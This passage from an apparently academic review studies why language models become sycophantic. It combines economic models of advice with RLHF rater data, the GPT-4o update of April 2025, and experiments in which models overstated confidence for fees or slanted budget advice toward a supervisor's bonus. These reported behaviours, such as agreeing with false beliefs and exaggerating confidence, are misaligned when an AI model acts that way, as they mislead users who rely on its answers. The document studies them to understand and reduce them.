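The sampling test is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of change. The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers. The agreeing answers may have scored well for being encouraging or assertive rather than for agreeing. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so whether approval training increases sycophancy overall depends on how large the gaps are and how often the starting model agrees.

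### What selection leaves out

Selection explains why a model without a career might slant its answers, but it does not reproduce the balance in the economic models. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, weak consultants misreport only some of their unfavourable surveys, because if they always agreed with the client, a contrary report would become valuable. A fixed reward model scores agreement just as highly when every answer agrees. The penalty for moving away from the starting model and any reward for accuracy limit the slant instead.

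Human raters might adjust if developers kept collecting new ratings, but Wen and colleagues found little sign of this. In their test with general chatbot preferences, evaluators approved 70 percent of the model's wrong answers after RLHF, up from 47 percent before. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging, so it was harder for them to become warier of the trained one. But Thaler's receivers knew that some senders were paid to please them, and still trusted those senders as much as the others. If raters behave the same way, the economic models will predict the direction of slant better than its size.

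Training may also stop well short of the best possible score. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited ratings and exact optimisation, but developers have limited data and computing power. The theorems therefore describe the direction of training, but not necessarily its final result.

A language model has no career, but it may act as if it had one when its instructions describe one. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model played a game in which it earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it. The user saw the result only if she delegated, and used it to revise her opinion of the model's honesty and ability. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, but it still reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail.

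However, the model did not play the equilibrium strategy. It exaggerated 72 percent of the time, whereas theory predicted that it always would. Its choices were consistent with the payoffs it expected, but it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a confident report. Its average estimate was 68 percent, when in fact she always would. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who trusted its reports would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71 percent came from missing information that even a fully sceptical user could not recover.

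*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found career-like behaviour in models that were offered no fee, feedback or future reward. The study asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. In some trials, the company would narrowly miss the target unless it cut this spending. In those trials, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when the target was safe. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the increase was 4.3 points.

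The difference of 3.8 points between the two is only weakly significant (p = 0.065, one-sided). A follow-up with four models gave stronger evidence. The increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. But three of the eight models in the main experiment showed no significant increase even when they reported to the chief executive. The experiment also concerns a supervisor's financial interests, not her beliefs, so it supports the idea that models defer to a boss more than the idea that they conform to a prior.

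### Testable predictions

Taken together, the economic models and the selection argument predict more slant under five conditions:

- The user's view is visible. The same question should produce less agreement with a false answer if the user gives no sign of believing it.
- The rater cannot check the answer. Training on ratings of long arguments or personal advice should produce more slant than training on questions with answers that a rater can quickly look up.
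- The model is unsure. Under moderate optimisation, agreement should rise most on questions where the starting model already gives the false answer fairly often.
- The truth arrives late or never. Immediate clicks should reward agreement more than ratings that users give after acting on the advice. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users learn that they were misled, but a taste for confirmation could outlast the delay.
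- The assistant has information about the user. Jain and colleagues tested this with requests for advice from people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Adding a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the user, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more likely to do so after unrelated synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, so a fair test needs a control with an equally long but impersonal history.

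## Whether human ratings reward agreement

The predictions in the last section assume that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with the user. This claim comes largely from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants of the time, and all of them adjusted their answers to the user. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user doubted an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the ratings.

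### What raters chose

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices between AI answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71 percent of the choices in data not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

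Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so an agreeing answer would win at most about 56 percent of comparisons with an otherwise equal one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 56 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points. If a model agreed with a false belief 30 percent of the time, training with this lead would raise that rate to 35 percent at β = 1 and to 59 percent at β = 5.

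Those figures are an upper limit, because raters in the same data also favoured truthful answers, and an answer that agrees with a false belief is less truthful than one that corrects it. The regression does not show which preference is stronger when the two conflict.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether people prefer agreement to correction. For each one, crowdworkers who could not look anything up chose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher on 95 percent of all the misconceptions.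 This last comparison favoured the agreeing answer, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a similar reward model.

The crowdworkers had not written the prompts, so they had no stated belief to defend. Some may have shared the misconception, and others were probably persuaded by a well-written falsehood, like the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Both explanations could hold even if the crowdworkers did not enjoy agreement.

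### What training on ratings added

When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers adopted users' wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But as Claude 2 was trained with the same reward model through reinforcement learning, it repeated more of users' mistakes and gave more biased feedback. The reward model's effect evidently depended on the prompts and the method of optimisation. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed.

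Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up by studying three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers, before they are trained on preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how this second stage changed the models' sycophancy scores, in percentage points.

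| Behaviour tested | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validates or spares the user in personal advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

The average change is about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Scores on personal advice, for instance, had risen by then from 41–53 percent to 75–84 percent. The largest later increase was 11.7 points, on stated opinions. It came when OLMo 3's developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, so it is hard to attribute to people preferring agreement.

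These results do not fully rule out a bias toward agreement in human ratings. In all three models, preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones did. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger models had written many of the example answers. Those models had learned from preferences, so a bias in ratings could have reached the small models indirectly.

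### Agreement with users who are right

If raters favoured agreement only when the user was right, they would be rewarding accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model label each claim a user made, with labels such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. The model also placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flagged unwarranted agreement when an answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and unwarranted pushback when an answer strongly challenged a valid claim.

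In one example, a tenant's landlord ignored black mould for six months while her daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to destroy his ratings by posting fake reviews from several accounts. A good answer accepts her grievance but objects to the fake reviews. The grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92 percent of the 299 answers checked.

The researchers applied the grader to the three datasets described in the previous section. The table shows how often the answer people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative, equally agreeable, or less agreeable. The margin is the first figure minus the third.

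| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. The margins were also positive in all three datasets when two other language models did the grading. Their grades often differed on individual pairs, but random errors of this kind would probably make the margins look smaller than they are.

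Some of the preference for agreeable answers is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted. In Chatbot Arena, unwarranted pushback was 4.1 points less common in preferred answers than in the alternatives, while unwarranted agreement was only 2.0 points more common. The pushback gap was also larger than the agreement gap in the other two datasets, though only slightly in HH-RLHF.

The margins vary with the kind of claim:

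| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena have almost the same margin for valid factual claims. They differ most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as an unfair account of a quarrel. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts does not by itself explain the difference, because HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's visitors both chose between replies to messages they had written. But the crowdworkers were paid to play the part of a user, so they may have been less attached to the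 beliefs they expressed. The difference could also come from the prompts, because more Chatbot Arena users seemed unwilling to hear criticism.

Users' willingness to hear criticism seems to affect which answers they prefer. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited feedback, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points.

The stakes of the conversation had no consistent effect. If clients value agreement less when a wrong decision would hurt them more, as argued in the section on taste, the margin should shrink as the stakes rise. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 percent at low stakes to 2.9 percent at high stakes, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percent. The Chatbot Arena result weakens the argument because its visitors are more likely than paid crowdworkers to have something at stake. But the grader inferred the stakes from the text, and some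 visitors may have invented their problems to test the models.

### How correct users can teach a habit of agreeing

A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from raters who have no bias towards it. Suppose that users are right in 80 percent of the prompts, and that raters pick the better answer 90 percent of the time whether the user is right or wrong. An agreeing answer then wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

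or 74 percent of its comparisons with corrections. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones will learn only this average. It will give agreement a lead of about one point on every prompt, including those where the raters preferred the correction. In the last section, a lead of one point was enough to raise agreement with a false belief from 30 to 54 percent.

Such a reward model resembles the restaurant owner who takes agreement as a sign of competence. Agreement is evidence of accuracy when most users are right, and the reward model relies on it because it cannot check the claim. If it could detect false claims, it would learn to reward correcting them where the raters did. The bias towards agreement should therefore be strongest on subjects where the reward model is least able to tell true claims from false ones. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model can favour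 whichever view the prompt expresses, so collecting prompts from both sides of a debate would not remove the bias.

Whether ratings reward agreement depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the raters. If only half the users were right, agreeing answers would win exactly half the comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that models might learn a general link between agreement and reward from datasets with many valid claims, and they suggest rebalancing the data. They did not train a model on people's choices in any of the three datasets, so it is still unknown how strongly a real reward model would learn to favor agreement.

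### Judges that follow written instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment used automated judges instead of human raters. As the last section described, a small model trained on rubrics for values such as supportiveness showed about 3 points more unwarranted agreement than one trained on rubrics for the opposite values. This is unsurprising given the wording of some rubrics. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

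A model trained with a neutral rubric showed unwarranted agreement on 37.9 percent of the test prompts. Rubrics that stressed the chosen values raised this rate by 2 percentage points on average, and rubrics that stressed the opposite values lowered it by 1. The gap between the two was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The average gap grew from 1.1 points after 250 training steps to 1.7 after 500, and was still growing when training stopped.

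The 1-point reduction is perhaps the more surprising result, because the opposite rubrics explicitly called for corrections and some penalised any answer that simply agreed. The model had only 3 billion parameters and may often have been unable to tell which claims were false.

The researchers had screened about 3,600 values to find 20 that made a judge favour sycophantic answers. Among randomly chosen values, those stressing "intellectual objectivity" or "clinical precision" reduced unwarranted agreement. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can produce slant without anyone preferring agreement, but not how often developers write such instructions by accident.

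### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a reward favouring agreement is the GPT-4o update described in the last section. In a short account on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI said the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but thought they had probably amplified the shift towards agreement.

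The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, measuring their clicks, choices between answers and use of the model. The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because OpenAI was evaluating the update partly by the same clicks that training had just rewarded. Only the expert testers gave any warning, because they felt that something was off.

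OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI was concerned about annoyance, but also about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour, because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

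The economic models predict the direction of this change, because users could rate an answer before they found out whether it was right. The quick reversal is also consistent with a company protecting its reputation. Users seemed to like the new version in the trial, but their feedback helped get that version withdrawn within days. People may judge an assistant's whole record more harshly than its individual answers, as Thaler's experiment with senders also suggested.

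However, the episode is a weak test of the models. OpenAI's accounts contain no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no comparison with a version trained without the clicks. They also don't show whether users clicked because they enjoyed agreement or because they took it as a sign of quality. The reputation model applies only to claims that could turn out to be false, so encouraging someone's anger looks more like serving a taste for confirmation.

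### Who rates, and what they are asked

The evidence is also mixed for personal advice, where a taste for confirmation should be easiest to see. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for such advice from three other datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which is the behavior closest to slant, so these raters seem to have wanted kindness more than agreement.

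The design of a dataset might affect whether its ratings reward agreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset whose developers deliberately generated answers that differed from one another, so annotators may have had more than tone to compare. For 44 percent of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing. One preferred an answer for its "measured advice" about how children develop. Having to give a reason may make people less inclined to reward flattery, though nobody tested this in the dataset.

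The margin was only 0.7 percent among the English prompts, so language does not explain why it was small. But among American annotators, it varied widely with the type of claim. The preferred answer was more agreeable by a margin of 10.1 percent when users made invalid factual claims, and less agreeable by 14.2 percent when they made contested claims about themselves. Each figure is based on fewer than 400 comparisons.

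Even raters with the same instructions may interpret a question differently, as people did in decades of research cited by Ghafouri and colleagues. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the instructions, researchers would have to show the same answers to different groups and vary the instructions.

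So far, the evidence supports the economic models' first premise, that people reward agreement, only under some conditions. Support is strongest in Chatbot Arena, where people bring their own questions, especially when they are wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter or do not want criticism. It is much weaker in Community Alignment, where annotators chose among deliberately varied answers. The general preference for agreement in these data is too small and uneven to predict how far a model will slant its answers unless we also know who rated the answers and what the raters were asked to judge.

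## When the judge must choose between two answers

Most of the ratings in the last section came from people who compared two answers and picked one, but most of the economic models covered so far have only one advisor. Hörner and Onuchic study a client, whom they call the judge, who must choose between two advisors, only one of whom is well informed. Their main application is the side-by-side comparison of chatbots. They find that the right way of choosing can give the advisors an incentive to be honest.

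### One informed assistant and one that guesses

Suppose the restaurant owner is the judge. She asks two AI assistants how many customers a second branch would draw each week. The correct figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2,000, so she expects 1,000. One assistant has sales data for the neighbourhood and knows the correct figure. The other has no data but can still produce a believable number. Both assistants know which of them is informed, but the owner thinks it is equally likely to be either. They answer at the same time.

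The owner also has a private signal, a rough estimate based on trade at her first restaurant. The estimate can be up to 600 customers too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. This is a signal noise of 0.6 on Hörner and Onuchic's scale, where answers run from −1 to 1. After seeing both answers, she must pick one assistant. Her payoff is 1 if she picks the informed one and 0 otherwise, and an assistant's payoff is 1 if she picks it and 0 otherwise. An assistant therefore gains from misleading her only if doing so makes her more likely to pick it.

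She can use her estimate to rule out answers, because any answer more than 600 away from it must be wrong. If she estimates 900 and the assistants answer 1,200 and 1,700, she can rule out 1,700 and knows which assistant is informed. If they answer 1,200 and 1,450, she can't rule out either. The lower figure is closer to her estimate but no more credible, because an error of 550 is as likely as an error of 300.

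### Why a coin toss rewards the expected answer

Suppose the informed assistant tells the truth and the uninformed one spreads its guesses evenly from 0 to 2,000, just as correct answers are spread. When both answers pass the check, each is equally likely to be correct, so the owner can do no better than choose at random.

Because a coin toss settles ties, the uninformed assistant has a reason to stop spreading its guesses. A guess can win only if it passes the check, and figures near the middle pass more often. A guess of 1,000 passes 58 percent of the time and wins half of those ties, or 29 percent of all comparisons. A guess of 2,000 passes 30 percent of the time and wins 15 percent. The uninformed assistant therefore does best to answer 1,000, the figure the owner expected. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a form of sycophancy.

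The same incentive ruled out full honesty in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, where the advisor's reward is the client's opinion of him, so two advisors who look equally credible must get equal rewards. Choosing between two equally credible assistants by coin toss would also give them equal rewards on average. But the owner here rewards an assistant by picking it, so she can treat the two differently.

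### Favouring the less expected answer

The judge can remove the incentive by favouring the answer further from 1,000 when two answers tie. Hörner and Onuchic call such answers "extreme", meaning only that her private information is less likely to make them look plausible. In the rule they work out in most detail, her probability of picking the further answer rises with its distance from 1,000. With noise of 0.6, it rises from 50 percent for answers close to 1,000 to about 61 percent at 1,500 and 80 percent at 2,000. The rule treats low figures the same way as high ones.

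The table shows how an uninformed assistant fares with different guesses when the informed one tells the truth.

| Guess | Passes the check | Wins overall with a coin toss | Wins a tie under the rule | Wins overall under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58% | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| 500 or 1,500 | 50% | 25% | 48% | 24% |
| 200 or 1,800 | 39% | 20% | 61% | 24% |
| 0 or 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 80% | 24% |

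A guess of 1,000 wins fewer than half its ties because the other answer is always further out. Every guess now does equally well, so the uninformed assistant has no reason to favour the middle and can spread its guesses evenly.

The informed assistant has no reason to exaggerate, even though the owner favours unusual figures. The extra reward for an unusual figure only makes up for the risk of failing her check, and the informed assistant runs that risk only if it lies. If the correct figure is 1,000, telling the truth wins about 66 percent of the time under this rule. Answering 1,500 would win at most 59 percent of the time, even if the owner picked that assistant whenever both answers failed her check.

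The owner identifies the informed assistant for certain whenever the other one's guess fails. With noise ε, the probability of this is

1 − ε + ε²/3 = 1 − 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.52

In the other 48 percent of cases both answers pass, and she picks correctly half the time. Overall, she picks the informed assistant with probability 0.52 + 0.48/2 = 0.76. How she breaks ties matters because it influences which answers the assistants give, although her odds in any particular tie are even whatever she does.

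An owner who knows her trade better is more likely to pick the informed assistant. If her estimate were accurate to within 200 customers, she would identify that assistant with certainty 81 percent of the time and pick it 91 percent of the time. If her estimate could be off by up to 1,000, those rates would fall to 33 and 67 percent. She is also more likely to be certain when the correct number is far from the middle of the range. With an estimate that can be off by up to 600, she is certain 70 percent of the time when the correct number is 2,000 but only 42 percent of the time when it is 1,000, because more wrong guesses are plausible near the middle.

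### Other rules and longer debates

Hörner and Onuchic prove that the owner cannot raise the 76 percent by committing in advance to a different rule. As long as the informed assistant is honest, the owner makes a mistake exactly when the uninformed assistant wins, so the owner's interests and the uninformed assistant's are directly opposed. By spreading its guesses evenly, the uninformed assistant can secure a 24 percent chance of winning against any rule the owner announces.

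A longer debate does not help either, because the uninformed assistant can still claim to be informed and imitate an honest expert throughout. Having the assistants answer in turn can leave the owner worse off than having them answer simultaneously. This happens in every equilibrium where the informed assistant is honest, if the second assistant sees the first one's answer and the noise is below 0.25. 76 percent is also the limit on the owner's chance of ending up with exactly the right figure, so choosing the right assistant does not conflict with learning the answer.

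The proof assumes that the judge must pick one of the two answers. If she could commit to rejecting both, she could ask each assistant which of them was informed and reject both answers if the assistants disagreed. The uninformed assistant would then gain nothing by lying, and she could identify the informed one every time. This works in the model because both assistants know which one is informed, whereas a real language model may be unable to detect whether its own answer is a guess.

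A client who has to act on advice may need to treat extreme reports differently. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) consider a client who has some private information and a single adviser. The adviser reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. Every decision rule that gives the client the best worst-case result has a "trust region". The client takes advice at face value if the belief it leads to lies inside the region, and otherwise acts as if her belief were on the region's edge. For example, if the region ran from 20 to 85 percent and a report would make her 97 percent sure of success, she would act as if she were 85 percent sure.

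The two recommendations are compatible. Dworczak and Smolin's adviser may be hostile, and an extreme report could lead the client into an expensive mistake. Hörner and Onuchic's assistants only compete for a reward, which goes to the one the owner picks. She could pick the assistant that answered 1,900 and still not rent premises for 1,900 customers.

### When errors become more sycophantic

In the basic model, only the uninformed assistant gives wrong answers. Hörner and Onuchic offer this as a theory of hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. Because wrong answers follow the same distribution as correct ones, they are not biased towards the owner's expectation on average. Two changes to the assumptions introduce this bias.

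Suppose that correct answers bunch together, with figures near 1,000 the most common and the likelihood falling in a straight line to zero at 0 and 2,000. The informed assistant still tells the truth. The uninformed one avoids figures too far from 1,000 and copies the distribution of correct answers within the remaining range. By Hörner and Onuchic's formula, the limit is about 870 customers from 1,000 when the noise is 0.6. Fewer than 2 percent of correct answers lie further out, so the errors are hardly more sycophantic than before.

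The effect is much larger when the owner is well informed. If her estimate is accurate to within 100 customers, the uninformed assistant stays within about 280 of the middle by the same formula, although half of all correct answers lie outside that range. A guess now passes only if it is close to the truth, so the assistant guesses near the middle, where the truth is most often found. Knowledgeable raters would therefore catch far more wrong answers, but the wrong answers they saw would be closer to what they expected.

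The other change is that one assistant starts with a better reputation. Suppose the owner thinks assistant A is three times as likely as assistant B to be the informed one. If A is in fact uninformed, it guesses only between about 667 and 1,333, while an uninformed B still guesses anywhere from 0 to 2,000. A gains more than B from playing safe because the owner leans towards A when both answers are plausible. For noise of 0.6, the furthest A guesses from the middle is 1,000 customers times the ratio of B's probability of being informed to A's, here 0.25/0.75. The owner's prior knowledge also helps her, and she now picks the informed assistant about 86 percent of the time.

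Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing these predictions by varying the subject of the questions, or the system name and reputation shown to raters, and checking whether errors move towards the expected answer. Their paper is theoretical and contains no such test. Showing raters a famous name cannot change an answer that a model has already written, so researchers would also have to train models on the raters' choices and then compare the models' mistakes.

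The result also depends on how the owner's errors are distributed. If small errors are more common than large ones, she finds an answer more credible the closer it is to her estimate, rather than judging it only as possible or impossible. Under some further conditions, the uninformed assistant then gives answers across the whole range but favours the middle. The owner still gives the less expected answer some advantage, but picks the more expected one when her estimate is near the middle.

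When the owner has only one assistant, which she can accept or replace with a fixed alternative, an uninformed assistant sometimes gives too many extreme answers. It does so because an unusual answer that passes her check is stronger evidence of expertise, much as contradicting the client was evidence of expertise for the bold consultants in the section on reputation.

### Whether raters would break ties this way

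Honesty is only one of the model's possible outcomes. In another equilibrium, neither assistant's answer is related to the truth and the owner picks at random, so she is right half the time. In a third, the informed assistant reveals only whether the figure is above or below 1,000, and the other picks a side at random. With noise of 0.6, the owner then chooses correctly about 68 percent of the time. Hörner and Onuchic show that the honest equilibrium is best for her, but they do not show that raters and AI models would reach it.

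The honest equilibrium also depends on how the owner breaks ties. She is indifferent between the tied answers, so she would lose nothing in that comparison by picking the more familiar one instead of following the rule. But this habit would change the assistant's incentives. If she always picked the more expected of two plausible answers, an uninformed assistant that answered 1,000 would win 58 percent of the time, twice as often as with a coin toss, until she noticed how often it gave that answer. Chatbot Arena's voters prefer agreeable answers on average, so they seem more likely to have this habit than the opposite one. Their votes are not a direct test, because they concern agreement with a user's claims, whereas the owner in the model has only a general expectation that everyone knows about.

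The model also assumes that the owner knows how accurate her own estimate is. If she believed it was accurate to within 300 customers when it could be off by 600, she would reject the correct figure half the time. In *'Identify the Expert'*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) found that people did worse than chance at choosing between two advisors, and that overconfidence in their own answers only partly explained this.

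In the experiment, 600 people in England and Wales answered ten economics questions, each with two options. After each question, participants saw the answers of two computerised advisors. The "Expert" always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The "Populist" gave the most popular answer from a pilot survey of 120 people, which was correct on only four of the ten questions. Participants knew how both advisors worked but not which was which. They then chose one to answer the questionnaire for them, earning £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they picked the Populist.

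The researchers divided participants into three groups of 200 and varied what each group saw before choosing. The last column covers only cases in which the displayed answers matched the Populist's more often than the Expert's.

| What participants saw | Chose the Expert | Chose the Expert despite more matches with the Populist |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 32.5% | 17.2% |
| Their own answers and score | 42% | 38.9% |
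| Another participant's answers and score | 34% | 33.3% |

Participants who saw a score could usually have worked out which advisor was the Expert. Someone who got four questions right must have agreed with the Expert exactly four times, so if she agreed with one advisor four times and the other eight times, the first was the Expert. Most participants still chose the advisor who agreed more often, even when the answers were someone else's. This suggests that they took agreement as a sign of knowledge and did not just enjoy being agreed with.

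Without a score, participants' poor choices were closer to those a rational person with the same beliefs would have made. On one question, participants were over 80 percent confident on average, yet fewer than 30 percent of them were right. Alysandratos and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to participants' stated confidence and found that a rational person would have picked the Expert in 28.5 percent of cases, even less often than participants did. The questions made the task unusually hard, since popular opinion was wrong on six out of ten. But raters are also likely to meet such questions, and their private knowledge can then lead them to favour the uninformed assistant.

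The model's proof of honesty still holds if the informed assistant makes mistakes, as long as the other assistant has only a degraded copy of the same information. It does not cover assistants that draw on separate sources with independent errors, as chatbots from rival companies might.

In training, developers often take both answers from the same model. The comparison still resembles Hörner and Onuchic's if the model looked up the figure in one attempt and guessed in the other. More often, both attempts rest on the same knowledge, and the rater may be choosing between two guesses. The tie-breaking rule then no longer removes the expected answer's advantage. With noise of 0.6, and a random pick when both guesses fail the check, a guess of 1,000 would beat a rival guess equally likely to fall anywhere in the range about 52 percent of the time, while a guess of 2,000 would win about 45 percent.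 A guess can now win by being the only one to pass the check, which happens more often near the middle. The tie-breaking rule doesn't offset this because it applies only to ties.

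## Changing how and when answers are graded

A rater comparing two answers can usually see the user's opinion and often does not know the truth. Developers can ask for her rating after the outcome becomes clear, or hide the user's opinion from her or from the assistant. They can also leave the ratings unchanged and correct the reward, or judge the assistant by its results as well as its words.

### Rating after the truth comes out

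In the reputation model, a consultant stays honest if the truth is likely enough to emerge before the owner judges him. Delaying ratings should help less if clients simply enjoy agreement, because even after learning they were wrong, they may still prefer an assistant that took their side.

In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered an experiment that can help tell these cases apart. They planned to have 800 American adults answer 30 multiple-choice questions each. The questions cover either English and maths or facts about American social groups that people often get wrong. After each answer, participants see an answer attributed to an AI, with a short justification, and say how likely it is to be correct. Participants also rate the AI's answer out of five stars, and have an incentive to favour the kind of answers they would want from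 an assistant. Half of them learn the correct answer before they rate and half afterwards.

The design varies how often the AI agrees with participants while keeping its accuracy nearly constant. When a participant is right, the AI agrees 75 percent of the time. The table shows how the AI responds when she is wrong.

| Version | Agrees with her | Gives the correct answer | Gives another wrong answer |
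|---|---|---|---|
| More agreement | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Less agreement | 25% | 47% | 28% |

No results had appeared by early December 2026. The most informative ratings will come from people who already know that the AI was wrong. If they rate it the same whether or not it agreed with them, while people who don't yet know the truth favour agreement, then agreement matters only as a sign of accuracy, and collecting ratings later would remove the reward for slant. If they still prefer an AI that shared their mistake, they value confirmation for its own sake, and later ratings would not remove that preference. If they rate such an AI lower, assistants could even learn from later ratings to correct people.

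When an AI disagrees with a participant and is wrong, the participant is sometimes right, and people may punish the AI specifically for contradicting a correct answer. Analyzing only the questions that participants got wrong would avoid this problem. The smallest effect in a pilot was a substantial 0.62 standard deviations, but the registration does not give its direction.

### Simulated hindsight

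Real outcomes arrive slowly, and a developer can't act on every piece of advice to find out whether it was good, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate the outcomes. In the main setting, a simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and may buy one. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer can't. In ordinary training, a larger model playing the customer compares two such conversations right after the customer decides. In hindsight training, the model first learns how the purchase turned out, for instance whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

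If a customer rates the chatbot immediately, she has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and her guess depends on what the chatbot told her. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by raising her hopes. The simulation works out the result of the purchase without relying on the chatbot's claims, so a false claim cannot improve the simulated result. This holds even when the simulation makes mistakes, because the chatbot cannot influence them.

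Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the customer's requirement, and making no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, but less if a cheaper product would also have met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
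| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although customers of the first would have been better off on average buying nothing. This is good evidence that the timing of ratings changes what training rewards. It is weaker evidence about conformity, because these customers had no opinion for the chatbot to confirm, and its false claims were closer to sales talk. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before either kind of training. Training on immediate ratings raised the score slightly to 0.700, and training with hindsight lowered it slightly to 0.667.

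The simulation was also easy to run because the products' features were on file. To rate advice about opening a second branch, it would have to predict how the branch would do, and any misconception in the prediction would carry over into the ratings. Feedback can also be one-sided. In the test with people, only buyers learned whether they had chosen well. Similarly, an owner whom the assistant talks out of opening a branch that would have succeeded never finds out, so later ratings catch false encouragement better than false discouragement.

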